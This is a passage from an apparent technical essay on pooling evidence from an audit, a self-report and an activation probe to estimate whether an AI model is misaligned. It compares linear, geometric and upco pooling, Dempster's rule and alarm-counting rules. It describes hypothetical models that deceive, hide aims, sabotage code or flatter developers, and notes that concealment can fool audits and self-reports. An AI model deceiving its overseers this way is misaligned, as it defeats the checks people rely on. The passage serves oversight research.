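Eventwise independence requires the pooled probability of an event to depend only on the sources' probabilities for that event. If there are more than two possibilities, linear pooling is the only kind of rule that meets this requirement and also keeps any opinion that all the sources share. The worked case has only two possibilities, so the axiom doesn't separate the rules there, but it does once the developer divides "misaligned" into, say, "promotes a company" and "sabotages code". If the audit and the self-report give these two equal probabilities, while the probe puts 90% of its 23.3% on the first, the linear pool is still 8.3%. The geometric pool falls from 2.6%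 to 2.3%, even though no measure's total for "misaligned" has changed.

Linear pooling has the advantage that nobody can shift its answer by redrawing the list of possibilities. A developer might want to trust the audit more about harmful conduct and the probe more about deception, but Dietrich and List point out that a linear pool has to keep each source's weight the same for every event, or the pooled probabilities may not add up properly.

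External Bayesianity requires a pool to give the same answer whether the sources update on news they all receive before pooling or the group updates afterwards. Suppose the developer finds something odd in the training data that is twice as likely if the model is misaligned as if it is not. The geometric pool rises to 5.0% in either order. The linear pool rises to 13.6% if the developer updates each figure and then averages, but to 15.3% if the averaging comes first. Someone who controlled when the news came out could therefore influence the linear result.

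Individualwise Bayesianity requires that, when only one source receives new information, the pooled result is the same whether that source uses the information before pooling or shares it with the group afterwards. Dietrich and List prove that only multiplicative rules meet this requirement.

Dietrich and List conclude that geometric pooling suits sources that have the same information but interpret it differently, while multiplicative pooling suits sources whose information is private, apart from some common background. If several climate experts start from a low prior and separate evidence takes each of them to 90%, the group's probability should be above 90%. If they all reached 90% from the same evidence, it should stay at 90%. Dietrich and List find a procedural justification for linear pooling, which can represent everyone's opinion fairly, but no epistemic one.

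An audit, an interview and a probe are much closer to the private case, since each provides evidence that the others don't.

The probe and the self-report don't draw on fully private information, however. A model produces its denial from its activations, so a probe that reads those activations overlaps with a self-report measure that records the denial. Dietrich and List recognize that multiplying goes wrong when information is partly shared or when private information is correlated. In the extreme case, the probe's result already contains everything relevant in the self-report, so the developer should drop the self-report, and the Bayesian figure rises from 15% to 18%. The earlier calculations for correlated measures gave between 14% and 25%. Overlap is therefore a good reason to adjust the Bayesian figure, but none of these adjustments brings it near the 2.6% from geometric pooling.

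Geometric pooling is more naturally suited to combining the judgments of the people who review the results. Suppose three reviewers have read the same file, containing all three results, and put the chance of a misaligned aim at 5%, 15% and 40%. Geometric pooling is meant for this kind of disagreement about how to interpret shared evidence, and it gives about 16%. Multiplicative pooling with a shared 1% prior would give 98%, which is badly wrong because it counts one set of results as three.

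### A defense of the zero veto

Baccelli and Stewart (2023), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, defend the geometric rule and the property of it that critics most often object to. They use the supra-Bayesian standard, in which an ideal observer updates on other people's reported opinions as evidence, and ask when a simple pooling formula gives the same answer as this observer.

Their setting resembles that of a team of auditors. Several scientists start from a common prior and divide the experiments among themselves. Each experiment rules out some possibilities with certainty but never rules out the truth. Each scientist then reports a complete probability distribution over the possibilities that remain. Baccelli and Stewart prove that, under these conditions, geometric pooling is the only pooling rule that always agrees with the ideal observer.

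Suppose the prior probabilities are 80% that a model is sound, 10% that it secretly promotes a company, 5% that it sabotages code and 5% that it flatters its developer. One scientist's experiment rules out sabotage, and another's rules out promotion. Anyone who knew both results would keep only "sound" and "flatters", still in the ratio 16 to 1, and would put the chance that the model is sound at 94%. The geometric pool gives the same answer, because it eliminates any possibility to which either scientist assigns zero and keeps the prior ratio between the other two. The linear pool leaves a combined 8% on sabotage and promotion, even though the experiments have ruled out both.

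The zero veto is an advantage here because every zero is correct. Neither the audit nor the self-report in the worked case rules out misalignment. If a developer rounds 0.74% down to zero, the theorem is no reason to trust the pool.

The theorem can still cover the worked case, but only if the list of possibilities includes the test results. That makes sixteen combinations, such as "misaligned, audit clean, self-report clean, probe alarm". The audit's distribution correctly gives zero probability to all eight combinations in which the audit raised an alarm. If the developer pools the three full distributions geometrically, only the two combinations that match the actual results have a nonzero probability, and the probability of misalignment is 15%.

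The same formula gives 2.6% when each source reports one number and 15% when each reports a full distribution. A developer can work out the test results from the full distributions and then use Bayes' theorem directly. Baccelli and Stewart acknowledge that their requirement is weak, and point out that linear pooling fails even this unless all the sources have learned the same thing. In the worked case, linear pooling still gives 8.3%. This is a good argument against linear pooling, but it doesn't support taking the cube root of three separate odds.

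### Upco and the meaning of a probe's score

Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, argue for a multiplicative rule that philosophers call upco. If one person gives an event probability *p* and another gives it *q*, the pooled probability is

*pq* / (*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*))

If a reader is 40% confident that a candidate will win, and then learns that an equally well-informed columnist is 80% confident, the reader should move to 73%. Averaging the two figures would give 60%.

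Their argument depends on how the reader's other opinions change. After changing the probability that the candidate wins, the reader can adjust the rest by Jeffrey conditionalization, which keeps fixed how likely everything else is given a win and given a loss. The reader then reads a second column, about a different race. The final opinions shouldn't depend on which column the reader opened first, but with linear pooling they can. In Pettigrew and Weisberg's example, a reader who averages ends up either 59% or 63% confident about the second candidate, depending on the order. With upco, the reader reaches 72% in either order.

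Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that upco is the only rule that guarantees this among those that meet four further conditions. The pooled probability must rise when one person's probability rises and the other's is 50%. If both people are at 50%, the pooled probability must be 50% too. Small changes in the inputs must not cause jumps in the output, and swapping the two people's opinions must make no difference. They don't claim that these conditions always hold. The last one fails whenever one source is better informed than the other, which they say is common.

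Putting the worked case's three figures (0.74%, 0.82% and 23.3%) straight into upco gives a badly wrong answer. The formula doesn't correct for a shared prior, so it counts the 1% prior three times and returns the 0.002% from earlier. The mistake is in the inputs, because under upco a source with nothing to contribute has to report 50%, and these figures all start from 1%.

Pettigrew and Weisberg also suggest a better input to upco. They show that upco has the same form as a rule for learning from the senses that the philosopher Hartry Field proposed in 1978. In Field's rule, a number β measures how strongly an experience supports a claim, and the new odds are β times the old odds. Someone who started at 50% would therefore end up with a probability of β/(β + 1). If β is a likelihood ratio, the rule is Bayes' theorem.

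A probe is much more like a sense organ than like a person giving an opinion. Its alarm has a likelihood ratio of 30, which corresponds to a "naive" probability of 30/31, or 97%. The clean audit corresponds to 42% and the clean self-report to 45%. If the developer starts from the 1% prior and applies upco to these three figures in turn, the resulting probability is 15%.

The same alarm can therefore appear as a naive 97%, which ignores the prior, or as 23.3%, which includes it. A developer who pools probe outputs needs to know whether they include the prior. A probe trained on equal numbers of lies and honest answers may produce naive figures. Averaging the three naive figures gives 61%, which is much too high because it ignores how rare misaligned models are. If a developer averages the probe's naive 97% with an audit figure that already includes the prior, the result has no clear meaning.

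### Measures don't have opinions

Pooling theory treats sources as agents who have weighed their evidence and reached a view. In *Pooling, Products, and Priors*, Pettigrew and Weisberg describe it as useful when we learn what other people think without hearing their evidence. The standard Bayesian response is to treat each reported opinion as evidence and update on it. When that isn't feasible, a simple pooling formula can serve as a substitute.

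A developer with an audit, an interview and a probe is in a different situation. The probe produces only a score, so the developer had to supply a prior and a likelihood ratio to get 23.3% from its alarm. That figure is what the developer would believe after seeing only the probe's result. Averaging it with 0.74% and 0.82% combines three opinions, each of which ignores two of the three results. The developer already has everything needed to calculate a probability that uses all three.

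Dietrich and List object on practical grounds that the supra-Bayesian approach requires a probability for every pattern of opinions the sources might report, given each possible state of the world. These probabilities are hard to obtain when the sources are people. When the sources are tests, the probabilities are detection rates and false-alarm rates. Developers don't know these rates well, especially the detection rates, and each measure's separate rates don't determine how often the measures err together. But researchers can try to estimate the rates by experiment, which is much harder to do for a climate expert's judgement on a question that arises once.

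Pooling formulas also depend on how often a probe fires on sound and misaligned models. A developer has to make assumptions about these rates to turn a probe score into a probability of misalignment. If the assumptions are wrong, the linear pool is wrong too, although averaging reduces the size of the error.

### When averaging is the right calculation

The best reason to average is that a developer may doubt that the probe's false-alarm rate is 3%, and a rule that responds less strongly to the probe may then look safer.

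Forecasters have had a similar argument about how to combine estimates. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who hears two expert probabilities for a claim, 10% and 1%, and doesn't know which expert to trust. The average is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2%. If exactly one expert is right, and each is equally likely to be, the average is the correct probability. On the other side, *Aggregating forecasts* gives external Bayesianity as the main theoretical reason for the geometric mean of odds and cites work by Satopää and colleagues as an empirical reason, but it leaves open how compelling the theory is.

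The two sides disagree about how much influence an extreme estimate should have. If one expert says 10% and another says one in a billion, the average is about 5%, but the geometric mean of odds is about one in 95,000. Supporters of the geometric mean can argue that a careful forecaster would give such a tiny figure only with very strong evidence, and that averaging discards that evidence. Those who prefer the average can reply that experts sometimes report the output of a calculation without allowing for the chance that the calculation is wrong. This second argument applies to an extreme figure from an automated test unless someone has checked the test on a great many models.

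Even so, an equal-weight average fits the worked case only on the strange assumption that exactly one of the three figures is right, with each equally likely to be it. A more realistic worry is that the probe is broken. Suppose that, before the probe is run, there is a 10% chance that something about the new model will make it fire whatever the model's aims are. If the probe works, the answer is 15%, and if it is broken, the two clean results leave 0.6%. Because a broken probe is more likely to fire than a working one, the alarm raises the chance that the probe is broken above 10%. Averaging the two answers with weights of 90% and 10%, which gives 14%, is therefore too high.

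That average is far too high, because the alarm is also evidence that the probe is broken. A working probe would fire on only about 3.5% of models that pass the other two measures, whereas a broken one fires on all of them. After the alarm, the chance that the probe works falls from 90% to 24%, and the correct answer is about 4%. Averaging over the ways a measure might fail is sound as long as the weights are updated once the results are in.

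Elkin and Pettigrew survey another approach, which avoids choosing a single number. If one person gives a claim 20% and another 40%, the group's opinion can be the whole range from 20% to 40%. In the worked case, the range would be 0.74% to 23.3%. This keeps the disagreement visible, which a single average of 8.3% does not. But like a linear pool, a range can't show how agreement between independent measures strengthens the evidence. With three alarms, the range would be 5.7% to 23.3%, and the Bayesian 95% would lie far above it.

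### Choosing weights

A developer who likes linear pooling could try to fix it by giving the probe more weight. In the worked case, a weight of about 65% on the probe, with the rest split equally between the audit and the self-report, gives the same 15% as the Bayesian calculation. This seems like a sensible compromise because the probe is the strongest measure.

The same weights no longer match Bayes' theorem if the prior changes or the other measure raises the alarm. With a 10% prior, they give 53%, while Bayes' theorem gives 67%, and matching it would take a weight of about 85% on the probe. With a 0.1% prior, the right weight would be about 60%. If the audit raises the only alarm and the probe is clean, the 65% weighting gives 1.2%, while Bayes' theorem gives 0.5%. That is below the original prior because the probe's clean result outweighs the audit's alarm.

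For some results, no weights give the Bayesian answer. If none of the three measures raises an alarm, their separate probabilities are 0.74%, 0.82% and 0.10%, and the Bayesian answer is 0.06%, lower than any of them. If all three raise alarms, the Bayesian answer is higher than any of the separate probabilities. Dietrich quotes a 1986 review by Genest and Zidek that found no definite guidance on how to choose or interpret expert weights. For measures of an AI system, the weight that gives the right answer also depends on the prior and on the results themselves, so a developer can't fix it before testing, and anyone who can work it out afterwards already has the Bayesian answer.

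## Dempster's rule and the paradox of conflicting evidence

Pooling formulas need a probability from every measure, even one that reveals almost nothing about the model. The theory of belief functions lets a source leave part of the question open. Arthur Dempster introduced the mathematics in 1967, and Glenn Shafer developed it into a general theory in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976). Engineers often use the theory to combine readings from several sensors, so it is an obvious candidate for combining an audit with a probe. But when two sources flatly contradict each other, the theory's central rule, Dempster's rule, can return complete certainty in a conclusion that neither supports.

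### Mass on sets of hypotheses

Suppose the developer considers three hypotheses: the model is aligned, it is deceptive (it has a hidden aim and lies about it), or it is confused (it makes false statements about its aims without intending to mislead). The theory assumes that exactly one of these is true.

A probability function divides a total of 1 among single hypotheses, whereas a belief function is built from masses that also add up to 1 but can be assigned to any set of hypotheses. For example, a developer would expect a clean audit from an aligned model, but also from a deceptive one that behaves well under observation. After such an audit, the developer might assign a mass of 0.2 to "aligned", 0.5 to "aligned or deceptive" and 0.3 to all three hypotheses together. The 0.5 supports the pair without favoring either member, and the 0.3 represents ignorance.

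The belief in a single hypothesis is the mass on that hypothesis alone, and its plausibility is the total mass of all the sets that include it. Here "deceptive" has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.8, because the audit provides no support for deception but does little to rule it out. A single probability could not record both facts. Under complete ignorance, all the mass is on the full list, so every hypothesis has belief 0 and plausibility 1.

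In *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, Dezert, Tchamova and Han interpret these two numbers in the usual way, as lower and upper bounds on an unknown probability. In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, Shafer (2016) considers that interpretation a different theory from his own. His belief functions measure the strength of evidence by comparing it with idealized examples, such as a witness who is reliable with a known probability.

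### How the rule works

To combine two sources, Dempster's rule multiplies every mass from the first by every mass from the second. Each product goes to the hypotheses that the two sets have in common. Suppose the developer reads a probe alarm as a mass of 0.8 on "deceptive" and 0.2 on all three hypotheses. Combining it with the audit gives six products:

| | Probe: "deceptive" (0.8) | Probe: all three (0.2) |
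|---|---|---|
| Audit: "aligned" (0.2) | Contradiction, 0.16 | "Aligned", 0.04 |
| Audit: "aligned or deceptive" (0.5) | "Deceptive", 0.40 | "Aligned or deceptive", 0.10 |
| Audit: all three (0.3) | "Deceptive", 0.24 | All three, 0.06 |

"Aligned" and "deceptive" have nothing in common, so the 0.16 falls on a contradiction. The total mass that falls on contradictions is the conflict, *K*. The rule discards it and divides everything else by 1 − *K*, so that the masses add up to 1 again. In symbols, for any set *X* that contains at least one hypothesis,

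*m*(*X*) = [sum of *m*₁(*A*) × *m*₂(*B*) over all pairs with *A* ∩ *B* = *X*] / (1 − *K*)

where *K* is the sum of *m*₁(*A*) × *m*₂(*B*) over all pairs with nothing in common.

In the table, *K* is 0.16 and the remaining masses add up to 0.84. Dividing these by 0.84 gives "deceptive" a mass of 0.76, "aligned" 0.05, the pair 0.12 and ignorance 0.07. This result is reasonable. The probe's evidence dominates because most of the audit's mass was compatible with deception.

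Dempster's rule requires what Shafer's book calls "entirely distinct bodies of evidence". Shafer once used it to work out which of two rooms in his Kansas farmhouse was the original building, combining hints from the ceiling, the crawl space and the neighbors. Critics complained that he offered only intuition about when evidence is distinct, whereas probability theory defines independence. Shafer replied that applying Bayesian conditioning requires the same kind of judgement. It is doubtful that an AI system's self-report and a probe of the system are distinct evidence, since both depend on the same activations.

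### Two doctors, and an audit and a probe

In 1979 Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy set theory, described two doctors who examine the same patient. One assigns a mass of 0.99 to meningitis, the other assigns 0.99 to concussion, and each assigns the remaining 0.01 to a brain tumor. They disagree about the likely cause but agree that a tumor is very unlikely. Combining their assessments with Dempster's rule nevertheless gives the tumor a mass of 1, which means certainty.

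The same thing happens if a developer draws overconfident conclusions from an audit and a probe. Suppose the developer reads the clean audit as 0.99 for "aligned" and 0.01 for "confused", and the probe's alarm as 0.99 for "deceptive" and 0.01 for "confused". There are four products:

- "Aligned" with "deceptive": 0.9801, a contradiction
- "Aligned" with "confused": 0.0099, a contradiction
- "Confused" with "deceptive": 0.0099, a contradiction
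- "Confused" with "confused": 0.0001

The conflict *K* is 0.9999. The rule divides the remaining mass of 0.0001 by 1 − *K*, which is also 0.0001, so "confused" gets a mass of 1. The combined result rules out deception, even though one measure raised a strong alarm for it.

*An introduction to DSmT* (2009), which sets out a rival theory, replaces the two masses of 0.01 with arbitrary small positive numbers and shows that the result is always 1. Even one part in a million from each source is therefore enough for certainty. But when the sources share nothing, *K* is 1 and the rule divides zero by zero, so it would have given no answer if the developer had put no mass on "confused".

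### Why the rule reaches this conclusion

Shafer gave the rule a clearer justification in 1981, using a story about coded messages that Wilson (1993) discusses in *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule*. An agent picks a code at random and uses it to encode a true statement. The receiver knows how likely each code was but not which one the agent used, so the receiver decodes the message with every code. Each decoding gives a possible statement, and the mass given to that statement is the chance that the agent picked that code.

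Now suppose that two agents pick their codes independently. The first agent's message has a 99% chance of decoding to "aligned" and a 1% chance of decoding to "confused". The second agent's message has a 99% chance of decoding to "deceptive" and a 1% chance of decoding to "confused". Both statements are true, so they can't contradict each other, which rules out three of the four possible pairs of codes. The remaining pair, under which both messages decode to "confused", had only a 1 in 10,000 chance at the start, but it is the only one left, so the model must be confused.

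Dempster's original explanation assumed that the sources were independent and then removed the contradictory combinations. Wilson points out that anyone who already knows that some combinations are impossible shouldn't assume independence. The story of the coded messages avoids this problem because the agents choose independently and the receiver discovers the contradictions only afterwards.

In this story, "confused" is the correct answer, but that depends on every source sending a true statement. An audit that misses seven in ten misaligned models doesn't meet that condition, because a clean result may only mean that the audit failed to detect misalignment.

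### Does the fault lie in the rule or the inputs?

Defenders of the rule blame the inputs. By putting no mass on any set that includes "deceptive", the developer has claimed that the audit rules out deception completely. The probe's masses also rule out "aligned". If both claims are true, "confused" is the only possibility left, and the rule correctly assigns it all the mass, however little it had from each measure.

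Bayes' theorem gives the same answer with such inputs, because a probability of zero stays at zero whatever evidence comes later. If the three hypotheses start out equally likely and the developer treats each source's figures as likelihoods, the theorem gives "confused" a probability of 1. This result is very sensitive to how close the zeros are to exact. If each source's zero is replaced with 0.001, subtracted from the figure for the hypothesis it favored, then "aligned" and "deceptive" get about 48% each and "confused" gets 5%. With 0.0001, the three are about equally likely. With one in a million, "confused" gets 98%. The paradox therefore requires sources that can exclude a hypothesis with far fewer than one error in 10,000, and no current audit or probe of an AI system comes close to that error rate.

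*Zadeh Example*, a guide to a software package for belief functions, reports that Rolf Haenni made a similar defense in 2005. It adds its own version of the problem, in which the first doctor never considered concussion and the second never considered meningitis. The guide therefore gives each doctor a separate list of diseases and assumes that the patient has a disease that at least one of them named. Dempster's rule then assigns 0.98 to "meningitis or concussion", and the tumor's plausibility is only 0.02.

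*DSmT* objects that Haenni solved a modified example and left the original problem open. This is correct, but defenders can reply that the example needed modifying because it described two fallible doctors poorly. The change is substantial, though, because it replaces the assumption that both doctors are right with the assumption only that at least one of them is.

Dezert and colleagues tried to settle the dispute by designing a circuit with three lights and two branches. One branch sends nine times as much current through light A as through light C, and none through light B. The other branch does the same with A and B exchanged. These proportions match the masses of 0.9 and 0.1 in Zadeh's example. When they simulated the circuit with both branches on, 45% of the current went through A, 45% through B and 10% through C. They concluded that nature doesn't follow Dempster's rule. But currents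 from two branches add up, so a circuit like this was bound to produce something close to an average. It also differs from Zadeh's example because all three lights can be on together, while the patient has only one disease. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that averaging is the right way to weigh evidence.

Their second example is more interesting because it doesn't depend on a tiny overlap. Adapted to this case, the probe's alarm puts 0.7 on "deceptive" and 0.3 on "deceptive or confused". The clean audit puts 0.9 on "aligned", 0.05 on "deceptive or confused" and 0.05 on "aligned, deceptive or confused". Dempster's rule returns exactly the probe's masses, as if nobody had run the audit. The result stays the same even if the audit's 0.9 drops to 0.1 and the difference moves to its other two sets. Again, an exclusion is the cause, because the probe rules out "aligned" and the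 audit doesn't distinguish between "deceptive" and "confused". An overconfident reading of either an alarm or a clean result can therefore erase the other.

Zadeh questioned whether anyone should combine such sources at all. Zadeh and Ralescu (1986), in *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, imagine a table with one row for each individual and one column for each source. Two sources are combinable only if some table fits both sets of masses without a contradiction in any row. The audit and the probe in the example fail this test, because 99% of the audit's column reads "aligned" and none of the probe's does. Yen, in *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, replied by building a different table from conditional masses, in which the restriction doesn't affect Dempster's rule.

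Zadeh and Ralescu's test is sensible for columns that record facts, but it is too strict for fallible measures. When all the masses are on single hypotheses, two sources pass only if their masses are identical. One of Zadeh and Ralescu's examples fails with masses of 2/3 and 1/3 in one column and 1/3 and 2/3 in the other. Measures with ordinary error rates disagree about some models even when they work as specified, and this disagreement is part of the reason for using more than one.

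The defenders therefore have the stronger mathematical argument, but the critics identify a real practical danger. People often write zero when they mean "hardly at all". Dempster's rule treats that zero as ruling the possibility out completely, and dividing by 1 − *K* removes the measure of conflict, the only sign of trouble, from the result.

### Counting the prior again

The rule can also fail without any zeros. When all the masses are on single hypotheses, it is the same as multiplicative pooling without the correction for a shared prior. In the worked case, it gives the same 0.002% if every source's figure includes the 1% prior.

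This helps explain a long argument about whether Dempster's rule generalizes Bayes' theorem. Haenni (1999), in *Bayesian Networks and Belief Functions*, called the Bayesian approach a special case of belief functions, and Xu, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Make evidence theory probabilistic again*, offer a new proof that the rule extends Bayes' theorem. *Why Dempster's fusion rule is not a generalization of Bayes fusion rule* finds the two rules compatible only when the masses are on single hypotheses and the prior is either uniform or expresses complete ignorance. In the worked case, both sides can point to a correct calculation, because Dempster's rule matches Bayes' theorem when the prior enters once as a separate source but can go badly wrong when every source's figure already includes an informative prior.

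### Six ways to handle the same conflict

Researchers have proposed many changes to the rule, most of which differ in where they put the conflicting mass. The table shows the results of applying the best-known changes to the audit and the probe from the paradox.

| Rule | "Aligned" | "Deceptive" | "Confused" | Remaining mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0 | 0 | 1 | None |
| Discounting at 90%, then Dempster | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.05 on all three |
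| Yager | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 on all three |
| Dubois and Prade | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.98 on "aligned or deceptive", 0.01 on each of the other two pairs |
| Murphy | 0.4999 | 0.4999 | 0.0002 | None |
| Smets | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 on the empty set |

Shafer's discounting adjusts the masses before Dempster's rule combines them. If the developer considers each source 90% reliable, each mass shrinks to 90% of its value and the remaining 0.1 is assigned to the set of all three hypotheses, which represents ignorance. The audit's masses become 0.891 for "aligned", 0.009 for "confused" and 0.1 for ignorance, and the probe's change in the same way. Neither source now rules out any hypothesis, and *K* falls to 0.81. Most of the surviving mass comes from combining one source's mass on a single hypothesis with the other's mass on ignorance, so the two main hypotheses end up with equal mass.

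Even slight doubt about the measures' reliability removes the false certainty. At 99% reliability, "confused" gets a mass of only 0.015. At 99.99%, it gets about a third, as in the Bayesian calculation with 0.0001 in place of the zeros. Unequal reliabilities break the tie between "deceptive" and "aligned". If the audit is 50% reliable and the probe 90%, "deceptive" gets 0.81 and "aligned" 0.09.

The developer has to choose those reliabilities. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* objects to discounting as a patch that people apply after seeing a result they dislike. That criticism is fair when someone discounts the probe only because it raised an awkward alarm, but it is much weaker if the developer sets the reliabilities before testing, using measured error rates. Even then, a single reliability is a crude summary of those rates. In the worked case,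 an alarm from the audit has a likelihood ratio of 6, while a clean audit has a ratio of 0.74, which is barely informative. Discounting both by the same percentage would hide this difference.

Yager's rule moves the whole conflict to ignorance, so two confident sources that contradict each other leave the developer knowing almost nothing. Dubois and Prade's rule keeps more of the information. When two sets contradict each other, it assigns the product of their masses to their union, assuming that at least one source is right. It therefore puts 0.98 on "aligned or deceptive", which fairly describes what the developer has learned. "Confused" has a plausibility of only 0.02, while "deceptive" keeps a plausibility of 0.99. *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule* rates this result above those of Yager and Smets because it is more specific.

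To make a decision, the developer may still need a probability for each hypothesis. If Dubois and Prade's result is split evenly within each pair, "aligned" and "deceptive" get 0.495 each and "confused" gets 0.01, which is the plain average of the two sources. This always happens when two sources put all their mass on single hypotheses. In that case, the rule preserves useful information about the disagreement, but converting its result to probabilities this way gives the same answer as linear pooling.

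Murphy averages the masses first and then combines the average with itself by Dempster's rule, once for two sources and twice for three. The averaging removes the zeros, and the second step strengthens the hypotheses with the most mass in the average. Newer rules often give almost the same result. Dezert and colleagues favor PCR6, which returns each piece of conflicting mass to the hypotheses that produced it, in proportion to their original masses. On these numbers, PCR6 also gives 0.4999 to each of the two main hypotheses. *A Novel Method for Pignistic Information Fusion in the View of Z-number* (2025) reports 0.4999 for each of two rival hypotheses in its own test of extreme conflict.

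Philippe Smets leaves the conflicting mass on the empty set, which contains no hypothesis, and reads it as a sign that the list of hypotheses may be incomplete. This fits the probe's false alarm on the model that told the truth as a Boeing spokesperson, because "aligned, but playing a role" was not among the developer's three hypotheses. A large mass on the empty set can also mean that a source is faulty.

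Wilson argues that an incomplete list needs no special rule, since the developer can add "none of the above" from the start. Adding it would help only if the sources left some mass on the new hypothesis, which an overconfident developer might not do. *The Unnormalized Dempster's Rule of Combination* (Pichon and Denœux, 2010) formally justifies Smets's rule, using a principle of committing to no more than the evidence supports. In practice, the rule's warning is useful only if somebody acts on it. Smets's method for turning masses into probabilities for betting starts by discarding the mass on the empty set and rescaling the rest, which in this example makes "confused" certain again.

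### Adding the second clean result

The tie between "aligned" and "deceptive" depends on having only two sources. The developer in the worked case also has a clean self-report. Suppose they read it as confidently as the audit, with 0.99 on "aligned" and 0.01 on "confused". Dempster's rule still gives the result that the model is confused, now with a *K* of 0.999999.

Discounting all three sources at 90% gives 0.90 for "aligned" and 0.08 for "deceptive". Murphy's rule gives 0.89 and 0.11. Both repairs act much like a majority vote, so the two clean results outweigh the single alarm. This would be reasonable if the three sources were equally reliable and failed independently. But skilled concealment can produce both clean results, so the second may add very little evidence to the first. The repairs prevent an absurd certainty, but two weak measures that the developer has overrated can still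 outweigh the alarm.

### What high conflict means

Several of the critics recommend checking *K* before trusting a combined result, although *Infinite classes of counter-examples* notes that there is no theoretical way to decide in advance how much conflict is too much. In the coded-message example, a *K* of 0.9999 means the agents must have picked a pair of codes that had a one in 10,000 chance of being picked. It is usually easier to believe that one of the assumptions is false, such as the assumption that both messages are true or that the list of hypotheses is complete.

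A Bayesian calculation makes this more precise. Suppose that *n* hypotheses start out equally likely, the measures err independently, and each measure's masses are the probabilities a Bayesian would hold after seeing that measure alone. Then the two results occur together *n*(1 − *K*) times as often as they would if they were unrelated. In the example, this is 3 × 0.0001 = 0.0003, so the pair should be more than 3,000 times rarer than if the results were unrelated. If the developer had thought there was a 1% chance that one of the measures was broken and its results had nothing to do with the model, that chance would now be about 97%.

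The factor of *n* matters because *K* alone can be high even when the sources agree perfectly. If the developer suspects ten hidden aims, and the audit and the probe both spread their mass evenly over them, only a tenth of the combined mass falls on matching aims. *K* is then 0.9, although the two sources have identical masses. Multiplying 1 − *K* by ten gives 1, which correctly indicates that the combination is unsurprising. A fixed rule such as "investigate when *K* exceeds 0.8" would raise more and more needless alarms as the developer added hypotheses.

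When the hypotheses are not equally likely, the developer can divide each product of matching probabilities by that hypothesis's prior and add up the results. For the clean audit and the probe's alarm in the worked case, this gives

(0.0074 × 0.233) / 0.01 + (0.9926 × 0.767) / 0.99 ≈ 0.94

A clean audit and a probe alarm therefore occur together almost as often as they would if they were unrelated. In the worked case, about 3.3% of all models would show both along with a clean self-report. That is uncommon, but it is little reason to think a measure is broken. The paradox appears only when the developer treats the clean audit and the alarm as near proof of opposite conclusions.

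High conflict can be a good reason to investigate, but *K* doesn't show which source is wrong. It stays the same if the two sources are swapped, so a failed audit could explain it as well as a failed probe. Adding a third source doesn't reliably settle this. With the overconfident masses, the audit and the self-report have a *K* of only 0.02 with each other, while each has a *K* of 0.9999 with the probe. A developer who blamed the source with the most conflict would always blame the lone alarm, even when a deceptive model had fooled the other two sources.

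## Any-alarm and weakest-link rules: what they catch and what they cost

Averaging and the repaired versions of Dempster's rule can let two weak clean results outweigh a strong alarm. A developer can prevent this by counting alarms instead of merging probabilities, and deciding beforehand how many alarms are enough to withhold the verdict "safe".

An alarm veto, or any-alarm rule, requires an alarm from at least one measure. A *k*-of-*n* rule requires alarms from at least *k* of the *n* measures, and an all-agree rule requires alarms from all of them.

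Each of these rules has a version for graded scores, and the weakest-link rule is the graded version of the any-alarm rule. If every alarm is scored as 0 and every clean result as 1, the worst score is 0 whenever at least one measure raises an alarm. The second-worst score is 0 when at least two do, and the best score is 0 only when they all do.

### The rules in the worked case

An any-alarm rule misses a misaligned model only if every measure misses it. If the measures err independently, the probability of a miss in the worked case is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.10, or 5.6%, so the rule detects 94% of misaligned models. The rule clears a sound model only if none of the three measures raises an alarm, so its false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.97, or 9.7%. For the two-of-three rule, the developer adds the probabilities of exactly two alarms, for each pair of measures, and of all three alarms together.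 The last three columns of the table describe 100,000 models, of which 1,000 are misaligned.

| Rule | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Misaligned models flagged | Sound models flagged | Share of flagged models that are misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any alarm | 94% | 9.7% | 944 | 9,596 | 9% |
| Two of three | 40% | 0.3% | 402 | 301 | 57% |
| All three | 5% | 0.003% | 54 | 3 | 95% |
| Probe alone | 90% | 3% | 900 | 2,970 | 23% |

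Requiring a second alarm cuts false alarms by a factor of about 30 but misses more than half of the misaligned models. The all-agree rule very rarely flags a model, though its flags are almost always correct.

The last row compares the any-alarm rule with using the probe alone. The rule catches 44 more misaligned models but also flags 6,626 more sound ones. Only 0.7% of these extra models are misaligned, which is below the 1% prior, because the probe's clean result usually outweighs an alarm from the audit or the self-report. The rule still withholds the verdict on them. A developer might accept this to guard against the probe failing, since its 90% detection rate is optimistic. If something about the new model made the probe useless, the audit and the self-report together would still catch 44% of misaligned models.

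The two-of-three rule is flawed in a different way because it counts alarms without weighting them by strength. It clears the model in the worked case, which has a 15% chance of being misaligned, but withholds the verdict from a model that passes the probe and fails the audit and the self-report, which has only a 6% chance. Withholding the verdict if the probe fires, or if both of the others do, would give a detection rate of 90.6% and a false-alarm rate of 3.1%. This is hardly better than using the probe alone, but it would no longer clear the riskier model while withholding the verdict from the less risky one.

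### More checks bring more false alarms

An any-alarm rule flags more sound models as checks are added, just as applying one probe to more answers produces more false alarms. If each of 20 independent checks wrongly flags 3% of sound models, the rule flags 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 46%, of them. An audit with 30 such checks, one for each kind of behavior it scores, would flag 60%.

Requiring three alarms out of twenty lowers the false-alarm rate to 2%. But suppose a hidden aim shows up in only one of the twenty checks, which detects it 90% of the time. The three-alarm rule then needs at least two false alarms from the other checks in addition to the real one, so it catches only about 10% of these models, compared with 94% for the any-alarm rule.

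Graded scores have the same problem. Suppose a model deserves a 7 on every measure, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The worst score averages about 6.2 with three measures and 5.1 with twenty, while the mean score stays around 7. A weakest-link rule therefore needs a lower pass mark as the measures become more numerous or noisier.

### Shared errors

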